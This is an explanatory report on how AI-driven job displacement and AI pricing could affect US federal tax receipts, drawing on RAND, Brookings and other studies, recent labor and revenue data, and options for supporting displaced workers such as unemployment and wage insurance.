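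The price of AI matters because it determines who gets the money that used to be wages. Suppose a company pays an analyst $100,000 a year, and an AI system can do the same work for $5,000 a year in running costs. A monopolist could charge almost $100,000 for it, so most of the analyst's pay would become the monopolist's profit. If many suppliers offered equally good systems, competition would push the price toward $5,000. The analyst's employer might keep the savings for a while, but its rivals could buy the same AI and undercut it. Customers would eventually pay less, and there would be little left in wages or profits to tax.

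If displaced workers stay out of work, the government loses income and payroll tax. It gains a smaller amount of corporate tax if AI is expensive, and almost nothing if AI is cheap. If the workers find new jobs at similar pay, they pay those taxes again, and tax on any monopoly profit is additional revenue.

### What 10 percent displacement could cost

A rough calculation, much simpler than RAND's simulations, shows how far apart these outcomes are. Suppose national income is 100, workers receive 60 of it, and federal receipts are 20.6. AI then takes over the work of 10 percent of the workforce, and output stays the same. If those workers earned average pay, they lose 6 in wages, on which they paid 20.6 percent in tax. If they earned twice the average, they lose 12, on which they paid 25.9 percent. The government collects 15 percent of any new profit, the rate Dynan and colleagues assume.

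| Displaced workers | Change in receipts, monopoly prices | Change in receipts, prices near cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay, no new jobs | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Twice average pay, no new jobs | −1.3 | −3.1 |
| Average pay, new jobs at the same pay | +0.9 | 0 |
| Twice average pay, new jobs at the same pay | +1.8 | 0 |

In an economy with $30 trillion of income, these results range from a loss of about $930 billion a year to a gain of about $540 billion. Receipts fall by 15 percent in the worst case, which combines high pay, permanent joblessness and cheap AI.

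The last two rows describe the economy after everyone has found work again. Price and Suresh of RAND are more pessimistic about the transition, warning that even if displaced workers find jobs with similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession. Federal receipts fell by about a sixth in fiscal 2009, during the financial crisis. In the example, six months without work would cost the government between 0.6 and 1.6 percent of national income in lost tax. With monopoly prices, tax on the new profits would cover that loss within the first year, so a shock on the scale of a recession would require more than the job losses in the example.

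Weaker spending could make tax receipts fall. Price and Suresh expect job losses to hurt other businesses too, which would further reduce federal and state revenue. Taxable profits might also come later if companies spent the first years paying for new equipment and deducting its cost.

Workers who find new jobs also often earn less than they did in their old ones. Dynan and colleagues cite Braxton and Taska, who found that workers without the skills for new jobs in their own occupation often take lower-paid work in another. Many people would therefore fall between the table's "no new jobs" and "new jobs" rows.

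### Is a monopoly better for the Treasury?

In the table, the government does better when AI is expensive. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) gives another reason for this. In its model, a monopolist produces less AI than competing companies would, which slows the switch from people to machines. As long as companies use both for the same tasks, workers' pay matches the price of the AI that can replace them, so a lower price reduces the pay even of people who still have jobs. Cheap AI would probably also displace more than 10 percent of workers, so the gap between the table's two columns may be too small.

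Competition among the companies that use AI has a similar effect. With the figures from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, ten equal competitors automate about 1.9 times as many jobs as a single company would, because each bears only a tenth of the lost sales.

But the government can only tax monopoly profits that it can reach. Besides moving intellectual property abroad, AI companies can reduce taxable profit at home by having the domestic business pay interest to a foreign affiliate, as *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, points out. If AI companies moved most of their profits abroad, the revenue loss under monopoly prices would approach the loss in the near-cost column, but customers wouldn't get lower prices. *Position* also cites Casas and Torres, who found that government revenue falls as automation rises.

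Even profits that stay in the country may yield less tax than estimated in the table. Fortune (2026) cites a 2024 IRS study that found an effective tax rate of around 5 percent on capital gains, while Dynan and colleagues assume 9 percent. Using 5 percent would lower the overall rate on AI profits from 15 to about 14 percent, a small change compared with the effect of profit shifting.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that AI owners may gain the power to raise prices as the technology becomes essential and fewer companies dominate the market. The government might then lose wage tax revenue while AI is cheap, and wait years before taxes on larger AI profits replace some of it.

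### Why highly paid jobs matter most

The November brief expects AI to hit lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hardest. Two examples show why that worries RAND's researchers. Both workers are unmarried and take the standard deduction in 2026. When AI replaces one of them, the employer saves the salary and its half of the payroll tax, and the whole amount becomes profit for somebody:

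| Salary | Federal income and payroll tax on the job | Tax on the resulting profit at 15% | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $11,500 | $8,100 | $3,400 |
| $250,000 | $81,900 | $39,800 | $42,100 |

The second job pays five times as much as the first, but replacing it costs the government about twelve times as much revenue. Losing a few hundred thousand of the highest-paid jobs could therefore reduce receipts as much as losing several million ordinary ones.

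The same examples help to explain Price and Suresh's statement that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match labor tax rates. Ignoring shareholders' own taxes, the government would need a corporate rate of about 21 percent, which is the current rate, to collect as much from the new profit as it had from the $50,000 job. It would need about 31 percent for the $250,000 job and about 40 percent for pay in the top bracket. Doubling the rate would therefore roughly replace the tax lost on the best-paid jobs, but it would raise far more than was lost on ordinary ones. These figures assume that companies pay the full rate on all their profits. Investment write-offs often prevent that, so the official rate might have to be higher.

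Matching the tax on wages is also a different goal from keeping revenue stable, because a higher corporate rate would apply to all corporate profits, including those unrelated to AI. Companies paid $381 billion in corporate tax in fiscal 2026, so doubling the rate would raise up to another $381 billion if they didn't change their behavior. That is about as much as the government loses in the earlier example, when AI sold at monopoly prices replaces workers on twice the average pay. The government would also collect tax on AI profits at the higher rate, so Congress could make up that loss without doubling the rate.

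Tax receipts depend just as much on what happens to these workers afterwards. Suppose the person on $250,000 finds another job at $120,000. The tax on the new job is about $35,900 and the tax on the AI profit is $39,800, for a total of roughly $76,000, compared with $82,000 before. The worker has lost more than half their pay, but the Treasury has lost only 8 percent of the revenue. If the AI is cheap and there is no profit to tax, the Treasury also loses more than half.

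### How cheap AI could shrink receipts

Governments tax dollars, so receipts can fall even when the country produces as much as before. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract, most of it paid to lawyers and partners, and AI then produces an equally good one for $10. Output adjusted for prices is the same, but $990 of taxable income has disappeared from the legal business. Price and Suresh warn that if this happened across the economy, GDP in current dollars and federal revenue could both fall even though real output held up.

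Profits would fall too, because cheap AI could replace or undercut many existing companies. But corporate tax supplies only about 7 percent of federal receipts, so even if it fell by half, the government would lose about $190 billion a year. Lower share prices would also reduce capital gains tax, though most of the lost revenue would still be tax on lost wages.

A fall in some prices does not necessarily cause deflation, a general fall in prices. The client who saves $990 on a contract can spend it on something else, which becomes income for another business and its workers. Computers and televisions became much cheaper for decades while overall prices kept rising. Total spending would shrink only if people who lost their pay cut back by more than customers increased their spending elsewhere, and the Federal Reserve could not or would not make up the difference. That could happen if millions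 of people lost their incomes quickly. If it does, Price and Suresh recommend using monetary or fiscal tools to stabilize spending, but cautiously, because borrowing to do so would add to the debt.

Falling prices would also make part of the revenue loss less serious than it looks. In the worst case in the earlier table, receipts fall from 20.6 to about 17.5. If output is unchanged and its total price drops from 100 to 88, those receipts would buy only about 3.5 percent less than before. But some federal obligations don't get cheaper. A debt of 100 would rise from 100 percent of GDP to about 114 percent without any new borrowing, and Social Security benefits do not go down when prices do. Deflation might therefore do more harm by making debt and pensions harder to fund than by reducing what the government can buy, such as new roads or computers.

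### If AI did all the work

In the same simplified economy, full displacement under monopoly pricing turns all 60 of wages into profit. The government then collects 15 percent of 100 instead of 20.6 percent, so receipts fall by 27 percent. The economy would have to be 37 percent larger to make up for the loss. In Dynan and colleagues' most drastic scenario, GDP is 35 percent above the baseline after thirty years. Extra growth of that size would nearly offset the revenue lost if wages disappeared entirely.

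If AI were priced near cost and other capital income stayed at 40, receipts in dollars would fall by 71 percent, to 6. Prices would also fall by 60 percent, so the loss in purchasing power would again be 27 percent, but a debt that had equaled national income would now be two and a half times national income. Receipts would be even lower if the companies that owned the AI reinvested all their profits.

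Full displacement is best treated as a test of the tax system. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Aghion, Jones and Jones showing that capital's share of income might level off well below 100 percent even with nearly complete automation, although others expect that share to rise further than it does in Dynan and colleagues' scenario. In an economy with no wages, most households could buy things only if someone gave them money. Price and Suresh recommend planning for a universal income or a similar program in case demand for labor falls sharply. Such a program would add a very large cost just as the government was losing its main source of revenue.

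### Where RAND and the Harvard and Brookings economists differ

The two studies make different choices about almost everything that affects the answer:

| | Price and Suresh | Dynan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses work | 10% of the workforce, or everyone, with large losses from highly paid jobs | 2% or 6% of workers, possibly with low wages |
| Total income | Wages become profits or disappear | GDP ends 16% or 35% above the baseline |
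| Price of AI | Monopoly or near cost | No separate assumption |
| Consumer demand | Falls when workers lose their pay | Could fall short, but outside the estimate |
| Period | A transition and a hypothetical endpoint | Thirty years of gradual change |
| Main result | Change in federal revenue | Change in federal debt |

The results differ mostly because of their assumptions about growth. Dynan and colleagues assume that something replaces the lost labor and that AI then adds to output, so there is more income to tax. In RAND's analysis, AI mainly replaces work that people already do, which turns taxed wages into lightly taxed profits or lower prices. Both approaches imply that the average tax rate falls when income moves to capital, but they differ on whether the economy grows enough to make up for it. ITIF's reassuring result also depends on continued growth.

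An Anthropic Institute model (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible paths to 2030, including an extreme one that combines fast growth with severe job losses. In that scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. At tax rates of 26 percent on labor and 15 percent on capital, that shift would reduce receipts by about 8 percent if income did not grow. But GDP grows by 15 percent a year, which would make up the loss in about seven months. Even mass unemployment might not reduce receipts if AI made the economy grow that fast and the extra output showed up as income. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment, and receipts would hardly change.

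Whether receipts fall also depends on how quickly jobs are lost. If national income normally grows by 4 percent a year, including inflation, about four years of growth would offset even the 15 percent loss in the worst case of the 10 percent example. Receipts would therefore still rise in dollars if displacement were spread evenly over the brief's 15 years. They are much more likely to fall if the job losses are concentrated in two or three years or cause a recession.

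RAND's recession warning and the Harvard and Brookings debt estimates can both be right. If receipts fell by 1.6 percent of GDP for one year and then recovered, debt would be only a few points higher in 2056, even with interest. Most of the 49-point improvement that Dynan and colleagues estimate could remain. But the loss would be a serious problem for the officials who had to pay for benefits that year.

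The main disagreement is over which workers permanently lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues leave the tax lost on displaced workers' pay out of their estimates. That loss could be large if RAND's researchers are right that AI will hit the highest earners hardest. If 10 percent of the workforce lost jobs paying twice the average and the government taxed the resulting profits at 15 percent, it would lose revenue equal to 1.3 percent of GDP a year. Over thirty years, that would add nearly 40 points to the debt ratio and cancel most of the 49-point improvement. If the losses built up gradually, the effect would be less than half as large.

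The evidence on this is mixed. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Manning and Aguirre, who compared workers' exposure to AI with how easily they could change occupations. People in more exposed jobs tend to be better able to adapt, which suggests that many lawyers and programmers would find other work, perhaps at lower pay. But millions of highly exposed workers would struggle, many of them in clerical or administrative jobs. So AI may disrupt highly paid work the most, as RAND says, but most of the people who never find another job may be those on modest pay. The Treasury would then lose much less revenue than if the best-paid jobs disappeared permanently.

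### What would make each model wrong

RAND's warning would prove too pessimistic if AI mostly helped people produce more, or if companies used it to do work that nobody does today, because new income would appear without old wages disappearing. It would also be too pessimistic if customers spent what they saved on cheaper services, since that spending would create other jobs and keep total income up. In that case, competition among AI companies would look much better for the budget than it does in the near-cost column.

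The Harvard and Brookings estimates would be too optimistic if AI replaced workers without adding much output. Some automation is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, so it could eliminate a heavily taxed salary and add almost nothing to growth. The estimates would also be too optimistic if companies invested less than expected because too few people could afford their products.

Cheap AI could also hold down tax revenue, even if the economists' growth forecast is correct. In their drastic scenario, the country produces 35 percent more. If competition passed those gains on to customers through lower prices, instead of leaving them with owners of capital, dollar income could rise little or not at all. People who kept their jobs would be better off than the economists assume, but the government would have hardly any new income to tax, and its existing debt would not shrink relative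 to GDP.

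## What do jobs, wages and tax receipts show so far?

By December 2026 the United States had seen nothing like the job losses or the fall in tax receipts in the gloomier models. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, and the federal government had just collected more revenue than in any previous year. But workers' share of income was the lowest on record, and productivity was growing faster than its recent average. AI could explain both changes, but so could other causes.

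### Few layoffs, but a shrinking labor force

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, Rainey reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). A single month's figure means little because the numbers vary widely. Brown reports in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) that the monthly change earlier in the year ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March.

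Most of the industries that lost jobs in November are not ones economists associate with AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Heavy investment in AI helped manufacturing add 13,000. These are net changes, so they can't be used to tell whether companies replaced some workers with AI while hiring others.

The unemployment rate has a different weakness, because it counts only people who are looking for work. It fell by 0.1 percentage points in November as the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people. The labor force has shrunk by 1 million over the past year, and if all of those people were still looking for jobs, unemployment would be about 4.6 percent. Some may have given up after losing work to AI, but retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labor force.

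Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks payrolls stalled because almost everyone who wants a job already has one. Wage growth doesn't fit that explanation well. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, and employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to offer larger raises.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a labor force of roughly 170 million. By comparison, Dynan and colleagues' milder job-loss scenario affects about 3 million people at a time. Even if all 208,000 workers had earned $100,000 and none had found another job, the government would lose around $5 billion a year in income and payroll tax, or 0.1 percent of its receipts.

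The true number could be higher or lower. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales. Others may replace people with AI without announcing it. The count also excludes jobs that companies never advertise.

### Are young workers losing out?

A company can shrink a junior team without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this in records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of workers. They compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI and adjusted for shocks to individual companies, so that one employer's bad year would not distort the result. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of more experienced people in the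 same occupations held steady or grew.

The study can't rule out other causes, such as technology companies correcting for too much hiring during the pandemic. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, a Tax Foundation article written when unemployment was 4.4 percent, sees only a weak case for AI as the main cause of the slowdown in entry-level office hiring. Muresianu cites an analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found signs of change in the labor force similar to those that followed technologies like the personal computer. But that analysis covers workers of all ages, so it could easily miss a large effect on people in their early twenties.

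In a November speech covered by Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr described "relatively little displacement" so far and some evidence that AI was adding jobs. But he also saw signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

Fewer entry-level jobs would barely affect tax revenue at first. A $50,000 job brings in about $11,500 in federal income and payroll tax, so 500,000 missing jobs would cost less than $6 billion a year, and tax on the employers' savings would offset some of that. The larger risk is that fewer junior jobs now could leave fewer people trained to become senior lawyers and engineers, who pay far more tax.

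### Tax receipts are rising, except from companies

The Congressional Budget Office compares receipts for the first seven months of fiscal 2026 with the same months a year earlier:

| Source of revenue | October 2024–April 2025 | October 2025–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and payroll taxes withheld from pay | $2,154 billion | $2,228 billion | +3% |
| Other income and payroll taxes, minus refunds | $545 billion | $603 billion | +11% |
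| Corporate income taxes | $255 billion | $197 billion | −23% |
| Customs duties | $59 billion | $190 billion | +220% |

Withheld taxes are the best early sign of AI's effect on revenue from wages, because employers deduct them from each paycheck. If many well-paid people lost their jobs, this revenue would weaken within weeks. It was still growing in the spring, though slowly. Congress cut income taxes in 2025, so slow growth does not necessarily mean pay is weak.

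Income tax and payroll tax receipts are less informative separately than together, because the Treasury divides withheld money between them using estimates and corrects the split later. In 2024 it moved $34 billion of past income tax into the payroll category, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). A correction of that size could be mistaken for a change in the job market.

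Much of the 11 percent, or $58 billion, rise in other income and payroll taxes came from delayed payments. After the 2025 wildfires, the government let affected Californians postpone their payments, and many paid in October 2025. Those payments probably account for about half of the increase, and possibly more, because some of that money would normally have arrived before the end of April 2025. An AI stock boom could also have contributed, since investors usually pay tax on their gains directly instead of through an employer.

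The same delay made October 2026 look worse than it was. Receipts that month were $35 billion lower than a year earlier, a drop of 9 percent, according to Reuters' *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (2026). Taxes that people pay directly fell by $29 billion because the previous October had included the Californians' delayed payments. Customs duties also fell. Almost none of the drop has any clear connection to AI, so the 9 percent figure is not good evidence that AI is eroding the tax base.

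Over the first nine months of fiscal 2026, total receipts grew by $142 billion, or about 3.5 percent, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). That is close to the rate of inflation. The full-year deficit rose by $217 billion, but Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) attributes this partly to tariff refunds and record interest costs.

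The fall in corporate tax receipts is more relevant to AI, because companies' profits were rising at the same time. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) cites official data showing that corporate profits grew by 9 percent in the second quarter. Much of the gap between profits and tax receipts probably comes from investment write-offs, which the 2025 tax law expanded to cover the full cost of short-lived assets, according to Muresianu. Models in which tax on AI profits replaces tax on lost wages could therefore be right about the long run but wrong about the first few years.

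### Why the labor share is at a record low

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the most widely quoted figure. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000 and 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crosby, and is now the lowest since the series began in 1947. Other measures give very different levels:

| Measure | Share going to workers | What it covers |
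|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 52.8%, second quarter of 2026 | Output of nonfarm businesses, with an estimate for the work of self-employed people |
| Commerce Department | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | Employees' pay and benefits as a share of all US income |
| Tax Foundation | About 70% since 1940 | Income after subtracting depreciation and taxes on production |

The Commerce Department figure comes from Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If workers' share of income stays below half, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which that has happened. The Tax Foundation's 70 percent figure is Muresianu's long-run average, which does not include the most recent lows.

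The Bureau of Labor Statistics measure can be written as a simple ratio:

labor share = hourly pay after inflation ÷ output per hour

If output per hour rises faster than pay, the labor share falls, even if nobody loses a job. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Hourly wages fell about 0.7 percent after inflation over roughly the same period. Together, those changes would lower the labor share by about 1.5 percentage points. This estimate is approximate because hourly wages exclude benefits and consumer prices can rise faster than the prices businesses charge.

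The decline probably continued into the summer. In the third quarter, labor costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). If businesses raised their prices at all, workers received a smaller share of each sale.

AI can't explain all of the labor share's decline since 2000. Reuters reports that the share stayed between about 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, so it fell below that range long before companies had chatbots. High inflation has also eroded pay recently. Tariff refunds may have added to company profits in 2026, depending on how government statisticians recorded them.

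Depreciation matters more for tax revenue. Suppose businesses produce $100, pay workers $55, lose $15 to wear and tear, and keep $30 as profit. They then buy a lot of computer chips that wear out quickly. Output rises to $110, pay to $56, depreciation to $22 and profit to $32. Labor's share of output drops from 55 to 51 percent, but its share of output after depreciation only drops from about 65 to 64 percent. Much of the income that appears to have moved from workers to owners has gone into replacing equipment, and companies can deduct that cost from their taxable profits.

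So the record low probably exaggerates how much taxable income has moved to capital. If faster depreciation explains part of the fall in labor's share, the government loses tax on wages without gaining an equal amount of taxable profit. Net income would also be smaller relative to GDP, so a budget projection that estimates the tax base from GDP could be too optimistic.

### Will displaced workers keep the labor share up?

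ITIF argues that the labor share won't collapse because people who lose jobs to AI will find others, as workers did after industrial machinery and computers spread. In its data, the share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023. Its 2023 figure of 57 percent isn't directly comparable with the current 52.8 percent because the two use different measures.

ITIF's point about jobs is stronger than its point about the labor share. An economy can keep almost everyone employed while workers' share of income falls. Unemployment was also about 4 percent in early 2000, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure of the labor share was 11 points higher than it is now. That measure has since fallen by an average of about 0.4 points a year, four times the long-run average decline that ITIF cites.

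ITIF also extends its one-year revenue calculation to a decade. Revenue would stay below its starting level in dollars only if the labor share fell from 57 percent to 47 percent by the second year and to about 21 percent by the tenth. The calculation understates receipts because it applies a 17 percent tax to wages but no tax to the profits that replace them.

Even so, flat tax revenue would not be enough for a growing economy. At ITIF's growth rate, GDP would be about 50 percent larger after ten years, so the same revenue would fall from 17 percent of GDP to about 11 percent.

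The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that the labor share could fall much further. Until now, machines have needed people to operate them, so investment in machines has usually made workers more valuable. If AI and robots could do everything people do, including building and running more robots, owners could keep expanding without hiring anyone. Over time, nearly all income would go to capital. Past recoveries would be a poor guide, because machines could also do any new occupations that emerged.

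Aghion, Jones and Jones show why capital's share of income might stabilize well below 100 percent. Their argument depends on some tasks remaining hard to automate and on how people spend the money they save. Suppose people spend $50 on products that machines can make and $50 on services that only people can provide, and AI lowers the price of the products by 90 percent. If people buy three times as many products, they spend only $15 on them, and services rise to 77 percent of total spending even though machines are producing three times as much. But if people buy twenty times as many products, they spend $100 on them, and services fall to a third of spending.

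The more likely outcome depends on the product. Few people want twenty times as many tax returns, but companies might want twenty times as much software or medical research. Customers may prefer people for care, live performance and some kinds of teaching, even when a machine can do the work. That would protect some labor income, but customers might not pay enough to keep labor's share of income at today's level.

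A large long-run fall in labor's share of income would matter for the tax system, but there is little sign of one in current data. If the share fell from 60 to 20 percent, federal receipts would drop from 21.6 to 17.2 percent of national income, assuming tax rates of 26 percent on labor and 15 percent on capital. The economy would need to be about 26 percent larger to raise the same revenue in dollars. ITIF is probably right that such a fall won't happen within a few years, but it relies too heavily on the assumption that labor's share recovers whenever workers find new jobs.

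### Is an extra half point to one point of growth realistic?

Recent productivity data are closer to the half-point boost in most of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios than to the full-point boost in the most drastic one. Output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the past year, compared with an average of 1.8 percent over the past decade, according to Axios. The CBO's baseline is 1.5 to 1.7 percent, according to Muresianu.

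But output per hour, unlike TFP, also rises when companies give each worker more equipment, so heavy investment in data centers can raise it even if the economy uses its equipment no better than before. The 3.6 percent annual rate in the third quarter is even weaker evidence because quarterly figures fluctuate widely.

The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?*, published in February 2026, concludes that most studies of the whole economy had found limited evidence that AI was raising productivity. It may have been too early to see an effect. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, in its discussion of AI, quotes the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The technology boom that raised productivity began about eight years later.

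New technology can reduce productivity at first because companies have to retrain staff and reorganize their work. A Federal Reserve speech, reprinted in World Commerce Review as *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, describes this pattern in manufacturing. It also notes that factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to change their layouts as well as their power source.

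Forecasters expect more from AI than the CBO does. The Budget Lab took its 2.5 percent productivity growth scenario from a survey of economists, technologists and others by Karger and colleagues (2026). The scenario adds 0.7 percentage points a year, which is within Dynan and colleagues' range. But the forecasts cover only about five years, while the debt estimates require faster growth for thirty years.

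By a standard approximation, AI's contribution to TFP is roughly the share of all costs that goes to the tasks it takes over, multiplied by the proportion it saves on them. AI could raise TFP by half a point a year, or about 5 percent over a decade, by cutting costs by a quarter on tasks that make up a fifth of all costs. Cutting the cost of those tasks by half would raise TFP by a full point a year. The CBO's assumption of a tenth of a point a year requires a saving of a quarter on only 4 percent of costs.

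AI's recent progress makes the CBO's assumption look too low. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The evaluation group METR found in November that the length of tasks, largely in software, that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months.

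Those results don't translate directly into GDP. Freelance projects come with clear instructions and need little contact with colleagues, while much of the economy is physical work such as construction and nursing. Even in an office, a company may gain little from faster analysis if a manager still takes two weeks to approve it. Muresianu notes that AI might do no more than keep productivity growth at its projected rate.

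Half a point a year still looks more likely to be too low than too high, since it requires fairly small savings in a limited part of the economy. A full point is plausible, and the boost could be larger if AI starts to automate research and then physical work. There is much less reason to expect the same boost every year for three decades. Three extra points of GDP growth a year for only ten years would make the economy about 34 percent larger, nearly the gain in the economists' most drastic scenario. Federal debt could then fall sooner, but workers might face thirty years' worth of job losses in one decade.

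## How could governments support people who lose their jobs, and at what cost?

Workers who lose a long-held job usually lose much more than the pay they miss while out of work. Governments can replace some of that income, help people move into new work, or create jobs for them. Most of these measures would cost less than the budget might gain from an AI boom. The exception is universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. At $15,000 a year for each American, it would cost nearly as much as the federal government now collects in taxes.

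### What losing a job does to people

Economists estimate how much income people lose after a layoff by comparing workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who keep theirs. In 1993, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan made this comparison using records from Pennsylvania and found that long-serving workers who left struggling companies went on to earn about 25 percent less a year than they otherwise would have. Someone who would have earned $60,000 a year would lose $15,000 of it, and the loss would continue long after unemployment benefits had run out.

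Sullivan and von Wachter matched Pennsylvania employment records to death records. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after a layoff was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected, and it was still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. If that difference lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would die one to one and a half years earlier. These men lost their jobs in a declining industrial region, so the effect may be smaller for office workers with better prospects.

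Automation can harm current workers more than those who enter the labor market later. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that switched at different times. The lasting harm fell on women who were already operators when the switches arrived. Young women who entered the labor market afterwards were just as likely to have jobs as before, because secretarial and restaurant work grew.

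Places that lost factories to Chinese competition followed a similar pattern, regaining jobs that went mostly to newcomers. Dynan and colleagues also cite Pierce and Schott, who found larger increases in fatal drug overdoses in the counties most exposed to that competition. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi found that mortality rose for fifteen years in areas exposed to the 1994 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, especially among working-age men. A study of plant closures in Austria found smaller effects. Men went to hospital more often for mental health problems, but overall health spending barely changed.

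Losing a job to AI could be worse for a worker than an ordinary layoff. Braxton and Taska attribute nearly half of the average drop in earnings after job loss to technological change, and Mei and Rindels find larger long-term losses when technology is the cause. AI could also affect more people than Chinese imports did, but the losses would probably be spread across the country. When a town loses its main factory, its shops lose customers and its schools lose tax revenue. A call-center worker's layoff in a large city is less likely to set off that kind of decline, but the worker may find it just as hard to get another job, since other call centers are cutting staff too.

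In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate that 37.1 million Americans work in jobs highly exposed to AI. About 26.5 million of them are in occupations whose workers could generally manage a job change. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, have little capacity to adapt because of low savings, older age, narrow skills or few local openings. Women make up 86 percent of that group.

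### Longer unemployment benefits

Unemployment insurance generally pays a laid-off worker about half their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. It would be the easiest program to expand because it already exists and officials don't have to decide whether AI caused the layoff.

Six months may be too short for someone who has to learn a new occupation. The cap also leaves well-paid workers with little protection. If a state paid at most $600 a week, a lawyer who had earned $200,000 a year would receive about 16 percent of their former pay.

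Congress could raise the cap and extend the benefits, but people would then have less reason to find work quickly. Marinescu and Skandalis found that job seekers search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out. Dynan and colleagues suggest that this might justify tying longer benefits to training or similar activities. They also cite Landais, Michaillat and Saez, who found that benefits should be higher when jobs are scarce. That makes sense because one applicant's extra effort then mostly takes a job from another.

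Many unemployed people receive no unemployment benefits, partly because the program excludes some workers, including many in the gig economy. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, notes that confusing rules and complicated applications also deter people who qualify. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that labor unions run jobless benefits and retraining, which would also bring more workers into contact with unions. This might help people navigate the system, but it would be a major political change, and the case for better benefits doesn't depend on it.

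Edwards (2026) considers health insurance the main obstacle to a long-term unemployment program in the United States. A laid-off worker can usually keep their employer's health plan for a time, but has to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. A family could therefore spend much of its unemployment benefit on insurance.

Longer benefits would also not help young people who can't get a first job, the group for which there is the most evidence of harm from AI so far. Someone who has never worked can't claim unemployment insurance, and has no former wage for it to replace. Dynan and colleagues suggest the government could encourage or subsidize employers to coordinate on junior positions. Companies have too little reason to train beginners who may later leave for a competitor, and even less if AI does the routine work that used to cover the cost of training them.

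### Wage insurance and the record of trade assistance

Wage insurance pays people after they find a new job. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US program for people who lost their jobs to trade, workers aged 50 and over could receive half of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. The 2009 rules limited the total to $10,000. A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 could have received $7,500 in the first year and the remaining $2,500 in the second.

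Hyman, Kovak and Leive tested the program by comparing displaced workers just above and just below the age limit. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), they found that eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percent over the first two years, but the effect then faded. Eligible workers earned $18,000 more over four years. The program brought in more government revenue than it cost, even before counting possible savings on disability insurance and other benefits.

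These results are encouraging for a cheap program, but the program was small and its participants were about 50 years old. If millions of people received wage insurance at once, some would take jobs that would otherwise have gone to others, so total employment and tax revenue would rise by less than the study implies.

The usual objection is that people will accept bad jobs because the government makes up part of the difference in pay. Dynan and colleagues find little evidence of this, because other research on TAA found no notable difference in long-run earnings. Fairness is harder to resolve, since two colleagues could do the same work for the same $45,000 and only the one who used to earn more would receive a payment. The economists suggest that workers could fund the program through a tax on their own pay, so that everyone pays for protection they might one day need, as with other insurance.

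TAA as a whole has a poor reputation. In *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue that past programs did little for the people changing jobs and raised costs for society. Their strongest support is a 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica, which estimated that TAA produced a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. Participants who trained gave up earnings while they studied and had not made up the difference within four years.

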